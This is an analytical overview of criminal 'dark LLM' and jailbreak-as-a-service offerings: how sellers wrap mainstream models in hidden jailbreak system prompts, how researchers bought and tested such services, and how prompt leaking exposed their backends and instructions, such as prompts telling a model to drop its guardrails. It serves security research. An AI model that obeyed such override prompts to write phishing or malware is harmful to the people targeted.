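# Jailbreak-as-a-Service and Criminal "Dark LLM" Services

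## What dark LLM services are and how the trade began

A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, the best-known product, is a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text or computer code in reply to a written request, or prompt. The companies behind these models filter prompts and replies, monitor accounts for abuse, and train the models to refuse harmful requests. These measures are usually called guardrails. Since 2023, criminals have been selling one another chatbots that supposedly have none. Such a service is called a dark LLM, whatever model it runs on, and sellers advertise it mostly for the routine work of cybercrime: malicious code, fake websites, and phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money.

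Most of the dark LLM services that researchers have examined sell access to a mainstream company's model through a jailbreak, although the name suggests a model that criminals built themselves. A jailbreak is input written to make a model ignore its guardrails. Selling continuing access to a mainstream model with the jailbreak already applied is called jailbreak-as-a-service.

### From question to answer

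In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied 14 paid services and 198 free public projects and described a common sequence. The seller picks a model, puts it behind a website or on a public platform that hosts chatbots, and advertises it on underground forums and marketplaces. The customer follows the advertisement to a storefront, pays, often in cryptocurrency, and gets access to a chat window. Some sellers use a bot on the messaging app Telegram instead of a website.

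Out of the customer's view, the seller's server adds a block of text, the jailbreak, to the question. The jailbreak can go in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions that reach the model with every user message, or around the question itself. *Surging Hype*, by Sancho and Ciancaglini of the security company Trend Micro, describes the services on offer in mid-2024 as using the second method. The server then sends everything to the model's provider through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, along with an API key, a secret code that tells the provider whose account to charge. The backend model, which produces the answer, replies to the server, and the server displays the reply under the seller's brand. A service built this way is called a wrapper. The provider sees traffic from the seller's account but cannot directly see the customer, which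 is a good part of what the customer pays for.

Kriminal, on sale in 2026 from $12.99 a month, is a current example. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the service takes payment in cryptocurrency and sends the same block of instructions with every request. It also reports that the website's code listed the AI companies whose models Kriminal rents. The main one was xAI, the maker of Grok.

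### Four products under one label

Some sellers of unrestricted AI offer an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, instead of a wrapper. They host an uncensored version, which never had guardrails or has had them removed, so they don't need a jailbreak and no model provider can close their account. FreedomGPT, which charged $10 per hundred messages, appears to have worked this way. Lin and colleagues followed its documentation to a download link for Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, a freely available model.

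Resold access is simpler still, since the buyer just gets the login to somebody's ordinary account, with its guardrails intact. In late 2023, researchers at the security company Sophos noted that many forum posts about LLMs were offers of compromised ChatGPT accounts, and they were unsure what a buyer would do with one. SC Media republished their article as *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*. A stolen API key has a more obvious use. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) points out that it gives a criminal access to capable models at the victim's expense and under the victim's identity. Using or reselling model access that is billed to a victim is called LLMjacking.

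Some sellers deliver nothing. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes its researchers' attempt to buy FraudGPT, a widely advertised dark LLM. After long negotiations, the seller sent the researchers a username and password that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for a "crack" that would get them past the login page. Other would-be customers had lost money to the same seller.

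These categories overlap in practice. A wrapper can run on stolen accounts, for instance. Evil-GPT, which cost $10 in August 2023, seems to have been a wrapper sold without access to a model. A forum user who claimed to have tested it said that it needed an OpenAI key to work. Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote in *Hype vs. Reality* that it might still be a bargain if it came with somebody else's key, a working jailbreak and a connection that hid the user's location.

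### Why sellers rent

A seller who wanted his own model could train one from scratch, which takes enormous computing power, data and expertise, or fine-tune an existing open-weight model by training it further on chosen material. Fine-tuning costs far less but is still slow by this market's standards. In July 2023, one Telegram channel began offering four supposedly distinct criminal models within days of each other. Sancho and Ciancaglini took this speed as evidence against the channel's claims, because even a dedicated team would need months to produce one customised model.

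Quality also favors renting. Some uncensored models are free, but Cisco Talos notes that the larger ones, which generally give better results, need more powerful hardware. Trend Micro researchers Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that none of the uncensored models available for download was as powerful as a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini. A criminal who rents benefits from research that cost legitimate companies billions of dollars.

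Sellers can also adapt quickly. If a provider blocks a jailbreak, the seller only needs a new piece of text, and if a better model comes out, the seller can switch the service to it. Cato Networks (2026), a security company, followed a seller called Trim, who in March 2026 was explaining on a Russian forum how to get malware out of Anthropic's Claude Opus. By June he was marketing a finished AI tool for breaking into systems, without having built a model himself.

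The drawback of relying on another company's model is that the company can withdraw it. On 4 January 2024 OpenAI retired two of its older models, and Lin and colleagues found that WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, which depended on them, stopped working. None of the three was running again by March, although switching to another model should have been easy. Sellers who have already been paid may not think the repair is worthwhile.

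### The rise and closure of WormGPT

In March 2023, a user called Last announced on Hack Forums, a large English-language forum with a busy market in cybercrime tools, that he was developing WormGPT, the product that made this trade famous. Jailbreaks were already circulating there for free, but according to Sancho and Ciancaglini, Last told forum members that jailbreaking ChatGPT was unreliable and that WormGPT was instead a fully customised system, free of OpenAI's restrictions. The earliest paid listing that Lin and colleagues found appeared on the forum on 12 April 2023. It offered CodeGPT, a product built on jailbreak prompts, for ten of the forum's own tokens.

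WormGPT went on sale in June, and Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* dates the launch post to the 28th. Its seller, Last, charged €100 for a month, €550 for a year and €5,000 for a private installation. Other reports put the monthly price as low as €60. The underlying model was reportedly GPT-J, an older and fairly small open-weight model with six billion parameters, which the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021.

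The first outside test came in July from SlashNext, a company that sells protection against fraudulent email. Its post, syndicated as Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), describes asking the chatbot for an email that would pressure an account manager into paying a fake invoice. Daniel Kelley, who wrote the post, found the result "remarkably persuasive" and "strategically cunning". He was judging a single email, and SlashNext did not report giving the same task to another model or sending the message to anyone. The test therefore showed that WormGPT would comply with a criminal request, but gave little evidence of whether the fraud would succeed. One buyer's review, quoted in ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?*, calls WormGPT "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT".

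On 8 August the journalist Brian Krebs identified the man behind the project as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer from Porto, after tracing Last's earlier forum names to Morais's social media accounts (Krebs on Security, 2023). Morais, who readily agreed to talk, said that about 200 customers had paid and that only 30 to 35 percent of the work was his own. He also said that WormGPT now blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime, among other subjects, and that he was working on blocking the invoice frauds that SlashNext had tested. On another forum, though, Last was still promising malware that hardly any antivirus program would detect.

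The headlines overstated how certain it was that Krebs had found WormGPT's developer, since he may have found mainly its salesman. Outpost24 noticed that Last had written in July that "their developer" was thinking of buying the whole project. A day later a second Telegram channel appeared, run by someone called darkstux, who sold WormGPT at $90 a month. Outpost24 thinks darkstux was probably the developer. Both channels closed when Last announced the end of the project, which he blamed on publicity, on 8 or 9 August depending on the account. The service had lasted about six weeks and taken in at least $28,000, by Lin and colleagues' later count. Some customers had bought yearly or lifetime licences.

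In his farewell message, Last conceded that WormGPT was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get similar results from GPT-J or better ones from a jailbreak. Much of the later writing nevertheless treats WormGPT as the one real criminal LLM. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought it was most likely the only custom model advertised on Hack Forums, but the only evidence for any special training is the seller's own word. SlashNext reported that he kept the training data confidential, and in his interview with Krebs, Morais named GPT-J but declined to say more about where the underlying models came from. WormGPT could plausibly have been an existing model with some additional training or with hardly any.

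### A name for hire

Imitators did not wait for WormGPT to close. From 22 July a seller called CanadianKingpin12 advertised FraudGPT, followed within days by DarkBERT and DarkBARD, at $90 to $110 a month, and from 3 August he deleted the advertisements; Sancho and Ciancaglini found no proof that any of them worked and suspected wrappers running on stolen accounts. (The security industry has an unrelated DarkBERT, a legitimate research model trained on text from the dark web.)

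The WormGPT name outlasted the product. Sancho and Ciancaglini report that by mid-2024 criminal shops were offering an "original", an "advanced" and an "ultimate" version without explaining how they differed. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) found that later sellers put the name on wrappers around those two models. One site using the name claims to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors, a figure that Ciancaglini and Sancho treat with suspicion. Rapid7 considers WormGPT a generic trademark for unrestricted AI by now, and buyers can't learn anything about the model from an advertisement that uses the name.

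### What Trend Micro saw in 2024

In May 2024 Trend Micro, which now publishes its research as TrendAI, presented an update at the RSA Conference, a security-industry meeting in San Francisco. According to TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, criminals "seem to have abandoned any attempt" at training their own LLMs and were jailbreaking existing ones instead. The company called the new offer jailbreak-as-a-service. Subscribers got an anonymous connection to a legitimate model (usually ChatGPT), a promise of privacy, and a jailbreak that the seller guaranteed would work and kept up to date.

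Sellers could charge for jailbreaks that forums gave away because they handled two problems for their customers. AI providers kept disabling jailbreaks with each model update, so a prompt copied from a forum might fail within weeks. Criminals were also wary of using ChatGPT through accounts that could be traced to them.

Some sellers openly advertised their services, including EscapeGPT and LoopGPT, as working jailbreaks of OpenAI's models. LoopGPT ran on FlowGPT, a legitimate site where anyone can choose a model and write a system prompt for it. BlackhatGPT's sellers marketed it as a new criminal LLM and showed it in demonstration videos, but when the researchers opened an address visible in one of the videos, they found a user interface that sent a jailbreak to OpenAI's API. Lin and colleagues paid for a service of the same name and never got access. TrendAI considered FraudGPT a probable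 scam because its sellers offered a detailed advertisement but no evidence to support it.

TrendAI's explanation was economic. Criminals adopt a technology when it pays better than what they already use, and training a model did not. TrendAI based this on what was publicly for sale in the spring of 2024, so it could not rule out that a group had trained a model and kept it private. The company expected fine-tuning to get cheaper and thought a second serious attempt at a WormGPT was increasingly possible. It still had not found one in its next full assessment, which SecurityBrief Asia's *AI crime matures as jailbreak, malware & deepfakes grow* (2026) reported in January 2026. However, Ciancaglini and Sancho listed fine-tuning of commercial models alongside jailbreaks among the sellers' methods, so the division between criminals who train models and criminals who jailbreak them was less clear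 than it had looked in 2024.

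## What researchers found by buying and testing the services

In 2023, Lin and colleagues bought services and tested them for evidence of which models produced the answers and whether those answers were useful to criminals. Advertisements could not establish either. The researchers presented the final version of *Malla* at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2024, but its results describe the 2023 market, when most sellers were renting models that are now several generations old.

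### What money could buy

The researchers gathered 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. They searched these listings with 145 keywords related to language models and found only 25 for criminal chatbots, which advertised 14 services from 11 sellers.

The team paid for ten services and got working samples of seven. It got two more as free trial copies. WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT delivered nothing, although their websites had promised to email access once the Bitcoin payment was confirmed. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when the researchers asked what the product could do, and refused to sell. Suspicion might also explain some of the other failures, but forum users who were presumably not researchers also complained of paying for WormGPT and getting nothing.

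Advertisements also stayed up after services stopped working. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still up, but only four of the nine sampled services still worked. Counting advertisements will therefore overestimate the size of this market.

Alongside the paid services, Lin and colleagues studied free chatbots on FlowGPT and a similar platform, Poe. A keyword search found 749 candidates, and an automatic filter for offensive text cut them to 571. The researchers sent each one a set of malicious requests three times and kept the 198 that gave at least one usable answer, though many of these often refused. There were 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT. Across both platforms, 184 could produce malicious code, 80 could write phishing emails and only 31 could build phishing pages.

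### Identifying the model behind the brand

The model behind each free project was easy to identify because the platforms display it. Most of the projects, 174 of 198, used GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Another 16 used one of two Claude models from Anthropic, six used GPT-4, and two used Pygmalion-13B, an open-weight model popular for sexual role-play. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 was popular because it had no limit on the number of questions and more jailbreaks existed for it.

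The models behind the paid services took more work to identify. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, which showed that they used two older OpenAI models, Davinci-003 and Davinci-002. XXXGPT ran on Poe, where the hosting page listed its model as GPT-3.5. The researchers found that BadGPT also used GPT-3.5 by watching the network traffic between their browser and its website. CodeGPT and MakerGPT were only jailbreak prompts.

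Some operators hid their chatbots' instructions, so Lin and colleagues used prompt leaking, which means sending a request that tricks a chatbot into repeating the text its operator placed before the conversation. They first tested the method on 143 projects with public instructions and recovered the instructions of 133, or 93 percent. They then used it on the 55 projects with hidden instructions and got results from 54. The method exposes a jailbreak but doesn't identify the underlying model.

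For the three remaining services, DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT, the team trained a classifier to recognise a model by its writing. The researchers put 20 requests for malicious code to six candidate models: GPT-3.5, Davinci-002, Davinci-003, GPT-J, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. They repeated each request at 21 randomness settings and collected 15,114 replies. Other software converted the text and code of each reply into a list of numbers, and the classifier learned which patterns went with which model. On replies held back from training, its precision and recall were both 0.87, meaning that it was right about 87 percent of the time when it named a model and recognised about 87 percent of each model's replies.

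Those scores apply only to the six candidate models. The classifier must pick one of the six, so if a service had been running on GPT-4, the classifier would have picked whichever candidate GPT-4 most resembled. The test on held-back replies would not reveal the mistake, since all of those replies also came from the six models.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a way around this. One version of the tool also chooses from a fixed list, of 42 models, and is right more than 95 percent of the time after eight questions. A second version records a numerical signature of a model's behavior. An investigator can compare this signature with a growing collection, and it need not match any of the signatures there. Pasquini and colleagues also showed that asking a chatbot what it is does not work. When they tried it, a small Microsoft model gave its name as GPT-4, and one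 from Alibaba gave DeepMind as its developer.

The classifier identified the underlying model as Davinci-003 for DarkGPT, GPT-3.5 for EscapeGPT and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored for FreedomGPT. All three results matched clues the researchers already had from the sellers' statements or the network traffic. Random guessing among six models would match all three about once in 216 attempts, so the agreement is some evidence that the identifications are correct, although neither the clues nor the classifier would be convincing alone.

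Six of the seven services with an identified backend therefore ran on OpenAI's models, and not all of them needed a jailbreak. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT passed the customer's question straight to the Davinci models, which Lin and colleagues class as uncensored because they answered harmful requests. "Uncensored" in this study can include a model that a mainstream company hosted and could switch off.

### EscapeGPT

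EscapeGPT, which went on sale in August 2023 for $64.98 a month, shows how easily these labels get confused. In the January 2024 preprint of *Malla*, Lin and colleagues list it in a table as running on an uncensored LLM, but in the text they identify GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak, which is a censored model by their own definition. The table probably records what the seller said, since their conference slides label the same column "Claimed Infrastructure".

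Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) give a third answer in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They mention reports that EscapeGPT ran on GPT-J, the open-weight model associated with WormGPT, and cite the seller's forum thread, whose title advertises a jailbreak.

The evidence for GPT-3.5 is much stronger. EscapeGPT's website sent requests with one field naming GPT-3.5 and another naming a jailbreak. Prompt leaking recovered part of a role-playing instruction that closely resembled a public jailbreak, and the seller's forum name echoed a phrase from the public version. The classifier also chose GPT-3.5 when GPT-J was among its options. The seller had no obvious reason to put a false model name in the traffic, though it was possible.

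### What the services produced

The researchers tested the quality of the services with requests taken from screenshots in the sellers' own advertisements. They used 21 requests for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites, and submitted each one to every service three times. Using tasks the sellers had chosen to show off should have favoured the services.

Lin and colleagues scored the replies in stages, always as a share of all replies:

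- Format: the reply contained what the request asked for, whether code, an email or a web page.
- Compilability: the code passed a syntax check and a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, accepted it. For websites the equivalent was validity, meaning that the page passed a syntax check and opened in a browser.
- Readability: an email scored 12 or lower on the Gunning Fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs.
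- Evasion: the item passed the earlier stages and a detector did not flag it. For code and websites the detector was VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products at once, and for emails it was a spam filter called OOPSpam.

| Service | Price | Backend model | Code: format / compiles / evades | Email: format / readable / evades | Website: format / valid / evades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
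| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 78% / 67% / 67% | 100% / 50% / 25% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 100% / 65% / 63% | 100% / 87% / 13% | 80% / 33% / 33% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 89% / 52% / 52% | 100% / 100% / 67% | 67% / 13% / 13% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 35% / 22% / 19% | 80% / 13% / 0% | 20% / 13% / 13% |

EscapeGPT and BadGPT both rented access to GPT-3.5, but EscapeGPT produced compilable code three times as often. XXXGPT, which used the same model, did so in only 5 percent of replies. The most likely reason is that some jailbreaks worked much better than others, since BadGPT usually returned no code at all. If so, customers were paying mainly for the quality of the jailbreak.

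The email and website figures rest on about 15 replies per service, so small differences mean little. The shortness of WolfGPT's emails explains its lead in evasion. They averaged 67 words, compared with 196 for the other services, which left less room for the words that OOPSpam counts as signs of spam.

The researchers also ran a survey to test whether the emails would fool people, which none of these scores measures. They showed 83 people in the United States a mixture of genuine emails, phishing emails written before GPT-3.5 came out, and phishing emails from the criminal chatbots. Participants recognised 78 percent of the chatbots' emails as phishing but only 69 percent of the older ones. The gap was wider for websites, at 73 percent against 58. About three quarters of the chatbots' emails urgently demanded account details or money, while most of the older ones more subtly invited the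 reader to open a document or get in touch. The survey is better evidence than SlashNext's admiring description of a single WormGPT email, and it suggests that the chatbots' phishing is easier to spot than older phishing. Its weakness is that it left out sender addresses and web links, which people use to spot real phishing.

### From code that compiles to an attack that works

A compiler checks whether a program follows the rules of its language, but it can't check whether the program does what its author wanted. A program meant to encrypt a victim's files will compile even if all it does is print a message. Passing a virus scan is also weaker evidence that malware works than it seems. Harmless code passes too, so malware that doesn't work can still get a perfect score for evasion.

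Two security professionals examined 30 code samples that had passed both tests and found that four were not malicious. The other 26 were written for real attacks, such as deleting files or stealing browser cookies, so most of the high-scoring code was at least aimed at the right task.

The hardest test was to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a particular flaw in a particular product. In the preprint, Lin and colleagues asked nine services to exploit five publicly documented flaws and received 125 replies. Of those, 90 were in the right format, 62 compiled and seven succeeded, or 5.6 percent of the total. The researchers did not have the vulnerable products and instead ran the code against WebGoat, a deliberately insecure teaching program, so the seven successes were against flaws of the same general type rather than the documented flaws themselves.

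For the final version, the researchers installed VICIdial, call-centre software that actually contained two of the flaws. The services had written 50 exploits for these flaws, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Five contained roughly the right kind of attack, while most of the rest printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. Seven exploits still succeeded against WebGoat, all from XXXGPT and BadGPT. Those two services were among the worst at producing code that compiled, which is another reason not to judge how dangerous a service is by whether its code compiles.

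The services of 2023 could therefore supply textbook examples of an attack, but in this test they did not produce a working attack on a real product. Lin and colleagues also looked for matches to their samples in real attacks. VirusTotal had no record of the same malicious code, and none of 71 real phishing emails or 36,343 phishing pages closely resembled the chatbots' output. This is weak evidence that criminals were not using the services' output, because a chatbot rarely writes the same thing twice.

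With newer models, output that looks right is more likely to work. In *PhishGen*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 14 models imitate four well-known login pages, then checked whether each page could steal a password. About 96 percent of the pages displayed properly, but only 39 percent of those captured the password and saved it for the attacker. The most common fault was that the page never stored what the victim typed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded 86 to 94 percent of the time, while uncensored models rarely exceeded 45 percent. Phishing kits that criminals had used in real attacks succeeded 58 percent of the time. Ji and colleagues tested the models directly instead of buying access from criminals, so a customer whose seller has a poor jailbreak might do worse. Still, the results suggest that a criminal who can get a strong mainstream model to comply has good reason to prefer it.

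### Prices and WormGPT's income

Prices ranged from a few dollars to $199 a month for BLACKHATGPT, about half the $399 that one forum seller wanted for a conventional computer worm. Lin and colleagues found no clear link between price and quality, but they could have detected only a very strong one, because they had only nine services and some charged by the month and others by the message or just once. The most expensive service they paid for never arrived. BadGPT, the most expensive monthly subscription they received, cost $120 and was among the worst. It did worse on nearly every measure than Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

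Customers could have got similar output for free if they had found a jailbreak that worked. The researchers tried 744 public jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, and only 96 still worked. On average, the code these 96 produced was slightly more similar to the services' code than the different services' code was to each other. One XXXGPT program was identical to one produced with a public jailbreak, except for the comments. The public jailbreaks had produced far more samples, which made a close match more likely. Still, because 87 percent of the public jailbreaks failed, a seller could save customers the trouble of finding one that worked.

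The researchers traced WormGPT payments to two cryptocurrency addresses. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the addresses received $28,325, with 27 Bitcoin payments worth $26,783 and 57 Ethereum payments worth $1,542. Lin and colleagues report that the amounts fit WormGPT's prices, but the Ethereum payments average $27 and the lowest reported price for a month was €60. The payments also continued for about a month after the seller announced the end of the project. Some of the money may have come from people who, like the researchers, paid and received nothing. The total is a minimum, since the seller could have used other addresses, and 84 payments would not account for the 200 customers he claimed.

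### The supply of uncensored models

Only one of the services in *Malla* with a known backend ran on an open-weight model, but such models are easy to get. In their 2025 study, Lin and colleagues tried to count the uncensored ones on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Testing every model was impractical because the site hosted some 700,000 language models and each takes at least ten minutes to install.

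The researchers relied instead on how models derive from other models and datasets. Model makers often state which older model they started from and which data they used. A model trained further on a collection of harmful answers is probably uncensored, even if it isn't described that way. The team built a graph in which each point is a model or a dataset and each link connects it to one it derives from. They labelled 1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 censored models and 171 datasets by hand, then trained a neural network to classify the rest. For each point, the neural network combines the description with those of its neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours it has learned are informative, and estimates how likely the model is to be uncensored.

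The researchers examined 17,104 models, most of which they had found by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and labelled 11,598 of them as uncensored. About three quarters of these are copies of existing models, compressed to run on cheaper hardware, so the number of distinct models is much smaller.

To check whether models labelled uncensored really were, the researchers sent 55 harmful requests to 84 of them and confirmed that all 84 were. They chose only 48 of these at random, 12 for each of four ways of making an uncensored model, and took the other 36 from the models that those 48 were based on. As a result, 12 compressed copies represented more than 8,600. The confirmed models still refused some requests. On average, they answered 69 percent without a recognisable refusal, compared with 23 percent for a group of censored models.

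The download figures cannot measure criminal demand, because they don't show who downloaded a model or why. Lin and colleagues present them as evidence of alarming scale, with 25 models downloaded more than a million times each. The most popular, at nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that the French company Mistral released without safety training for developers to build on. It counts as uncensored because Mistral had not trained it to refuse, and researchers and businesses have many ordinary reasons to download it. The ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of all downloads in the study, and most of them are general-purpose models from legitimate developers.

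The study's evidence suggests that people actually use uncensored models mostly for sexual content. Of 52 websites that the researchers confirmed were running uncensored models, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Among 229 open-source applications on the code-sharing site GitHub, they found none built for hacking.

The researchers searched 16,106 listings on three criminal forums for the names of the models and found 32 relevant ones, about 0.2 percent. This will be an undercount, because sellers who hide their backend model will not name it in an advertisement. Twenty of the 32 listings promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up an uncensored model at home as a free alternative to services such as WormGPT, and one of them supplied the script.

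## What investigations of single services reveal

Lin and colleagues tested the services of 2023. Most of what researchers know about later services comes from security companies. These companies usually examine one product at a time by questioning the chatbot and looking for code or instructions the seller failed to hide.

### Two WormGPTs on Telegram

In June 2025 Simonovich, a researcher at Cato Networks, described two chatbots that sellers were offering as WormGPT through Telegram. A user called xzin0vich had announced the first on 26 October 2024 on BreachForums, a forum known for trading stolen data, and ran a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members. A user called keanu announced the second on 25 February 2025. Simonovich asked each chatbot for a phishing email and a script to collect login details from a Windows 11 computer. Both complied, but Simonovich does not report running either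 script.

Simonovich used jailbreak techniques on the criminals' chatbots to identify their backend models. Keanu's chatbot replied that it ran on Grok. It also revealed its system prompt, which gave the model a character to play and instructed it to bypass its guardrails. A few days later Simonovich extracted a revised system prompt, in which keanu had added instructions not to reveal it. The chatbot's answer about its model would be weak evidence by itself, since Pasquini and colleagues found models that named the wrong maker. The leaked instructions are better evidence of how the product worked, and the revision suggests that keanu was still maintaining it.

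The other chatbot's system prompt included an instruction not to answer as the standard Mixtral model. Mixtral is an open-weight model from Mistral that contains several sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token, or piece of text. When questioned, the chatbot also gave two technical details that match Mixtral, including the use of two experts at a time. Simonovich concluded with high confidence that Mixtral was the backend model. The system prompt is stronger evidence than the technical details, because xzin0vich had little reason to mention Mixtral in hidden instructions to some other model. A language model cannot inspect its own design, and Mistral had published both numbers, so another model could have repeated them from its training data.

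Simonovich also thought that xzin0vich had probably fine-tuned Mixtral on criminal material, but a leaked system prompt cannot show that. The prompt also doesn't show whether xzin0vich ran the model on his own hardware or rented hardware from a hosting company, which is important to anyone trying to shut the service down.

Cato Networks found a similar arrangement behind a larger product, Nytheon AI. According to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*, Nytheon's operators combined several legitimate models into six services. A system prompt of about 1,000 tokens instructed Nytheon to ignore content policies.

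### Kriminal's list of suppliers

The evidence about Kriminal is better, because its operators left a list of suppliers in their website's code. In an advertisement on a cybercrime network, they had described the product as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". When ThreatDown examined the code that the website sends to every visitor's browser, it found three suppliers, each with a link to the page where an account holder buys more credit:

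- xAI, which the code describes as the main engine for all chats, with several versions of Grok 3.
- OpenRouter, a company that gives access to many developers' models through one account. Kriminal used it for Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.3.
- Tavily, which provides web searches.

The billing links suggest that the operators wrote this list for their own use, so they had no obvious reason to falsify it.

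ThreatDown then asked the chatbot to drop its character, and Kriminal's default model replied that it was Grok 4, made by xAI. It also named Tavily as its search provider and revealed its system prompt, which assigns it the name Kriminal and instructs it to disregard earlier limits on its answers. If that text is genuine, the advertisement was false, and Kriminal is a jailbreak wrapped around other companies' APIs.

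SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats the chatbot's answers as independent confirmation. ThreatDown more cautiously calls them suggestive, since operators can make a chatbot give any answer they like. The code and the answers both point to xAI, but to different versions of Grok. The supplier list may have been out of date, or the model may have misidentified its own version. In either case, the operators would still be renting from xAI, so the main finding would stand.

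The evidence for Claude is much weaker. Kriminal's code labels one option, called CIPHER, as Claude and offers it for long documents at 15 cents a message. But Anthropic is not among the suppliers with billing links, the code does not show how Kriminal gets access to Claude, and none of the chatbot's published answers confirms that CIPHER is Claude. ThreatDown nevertheless concludes that Claude handles the long documents. CIPHER could equally be a cheaper model labeled as Claude.

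Kriminal's five price tiers look like those of an ordinary software company:

| Tier | Monthly price | Messages a month | Price per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | – |
| Agent | $12.99 | About 200 | 6.5 cents |
| Operative | $34.99 | About 600 | 5.8 cents |
| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | About 1,200 | 5.0 cents |
| Ghost | $99 | About 1,800 | 5.5 cents |

Customers can also pay 10 cents for a single message to the default model. The Ghost tier costs slightly more per message than Shadow Dev but adds four specialised characters for work such as writing exploits and inventing false identities. One character's description mentions money flows and asset tracing. ThreatDown interprets this as an offer of help with money laundering, though it could also describe a fraud investigator's work.

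Figures on Kriminal's website suggest a small business, although ThreatDown calls it one of the most popular tools in the criminal AI market. The site advertised more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages sent. If those are running totals, the average user had sent about eight messages, and at 10 cents each, all the messages would have been worth about $1,840. Sellers have reason to exaggerate such figures, so the true ones may be lower.

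ThreatDown's article makes a strong case that Kriminal rents Grok, but it doesn't show how often the jailbreak works. It also reports no test of Kriminal's malware or phishing emails.

### Untested claims and a leak

Researchers know much less about MessiahGPT, whose operator advertised it on BreachForums from $8 a month. The operator claims to have trained a 128-expert model from scratch, partly on leaked documents and dark-web archives. The advertisement includes a table in which ChatGPT-4o and two other mainstream models refuse requests that MessiahGPT fulfils. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) states as fact that MessiahGPT is not a jailbroken commercial model, but acknowledges a few sentences later that the technical claims are unverifiable.

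Trellix, a security company, had evidence only for the second statement. It reports no test of MessiahGPT, although the service offered 50 free questions without registration. The price also makes the story doubtful, because an operator who had trained such a model would need to sell a great many $8 subscriptions to recover the cost. Ticong (2026) notes in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* that the public website uses milder language than the forum advertisement, offering help with coding and penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission).

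Sophos tested Luciferus, a service that a seller called Optimus_Prime advertised on the Exploit forum on 24 August 2026. The seller claimed that it used a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos could not verify this or any of the seller's claims about performance and privacy. Sophos researchers suspected, with low confidence, that the service ran on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba that anyone can download. The price was also uncertain, because the forum listed three plans at $35 to $75 a month, while the seller's website listed three with different names at $22 to $47.14.

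Sophos researchers used the cheapest Luciferus plan to request a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. Luciferus returned source code and an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code, so the test showed only that Luciferus would comply with one criminal request. SlashNext had shown the same about WormGPT three years earlier.

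A leak gave researchers a fuller view of another service. Analysts from Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and ITMO University in St Petersburg studied its source code and found that it ran on an open Mistral model, which based its answers on publicly available articles about cybersecurity. The system prompt instructed the model to pretend to be an AI without restrictions. The seller had promised automatic scanning of networks and viruses that rewrite themselves to avoid detection, but the analysts found neither feature existed. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that more than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid. Morais had claimed the same number of paying customers for WormGPT.

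According to Kommersant's headline, sellers are passing off ordinary models as "hacker AI" for $60 to $700. That price range covers the wider market, but the detailed evidence comes from this one service. Still, the analysts had its source code, which is harder to dispute than a chatbot's answers and let them check the advertised features one by one.

### How typical these services are

Another Russian security company, BI.ZONE, describes the market differently. Its *Dark AI* (2026) estimates that only about 30 percent of the uncensored models on underground forums are public models with a jailbreak already applied, and that the other 70 percent are open-source models fine-tuned to produce malicious content. Prices run from nothing to $990 a month.

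These proportions are not directly comparable with the investigations of Kriminal and keanu's WormGPT, which they seem to contradict. BI.ZONE included free models that anyone can download, whereas Kriminal is a business. BI.ZONE also does not say how many products it counted or how it determined what each one ran on. If it relied on advertisements, some of the models it counted as fine-tuned could be wrappers.

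The investigations of single services cannot establish the proportions either. There are only a handful, and companies that sell security products chose which services to examine. Simonovich's article, for example, ends by recommending Cato's own products. Careless sellers are probably overrepresented too. Researchers have something to publish when a chatbot reveals its system prompt or a website lists its suppliers, but a seller who hides the backend model well may never appear in a report. Wrappers could be overrepresented because they have a supplier to expose.

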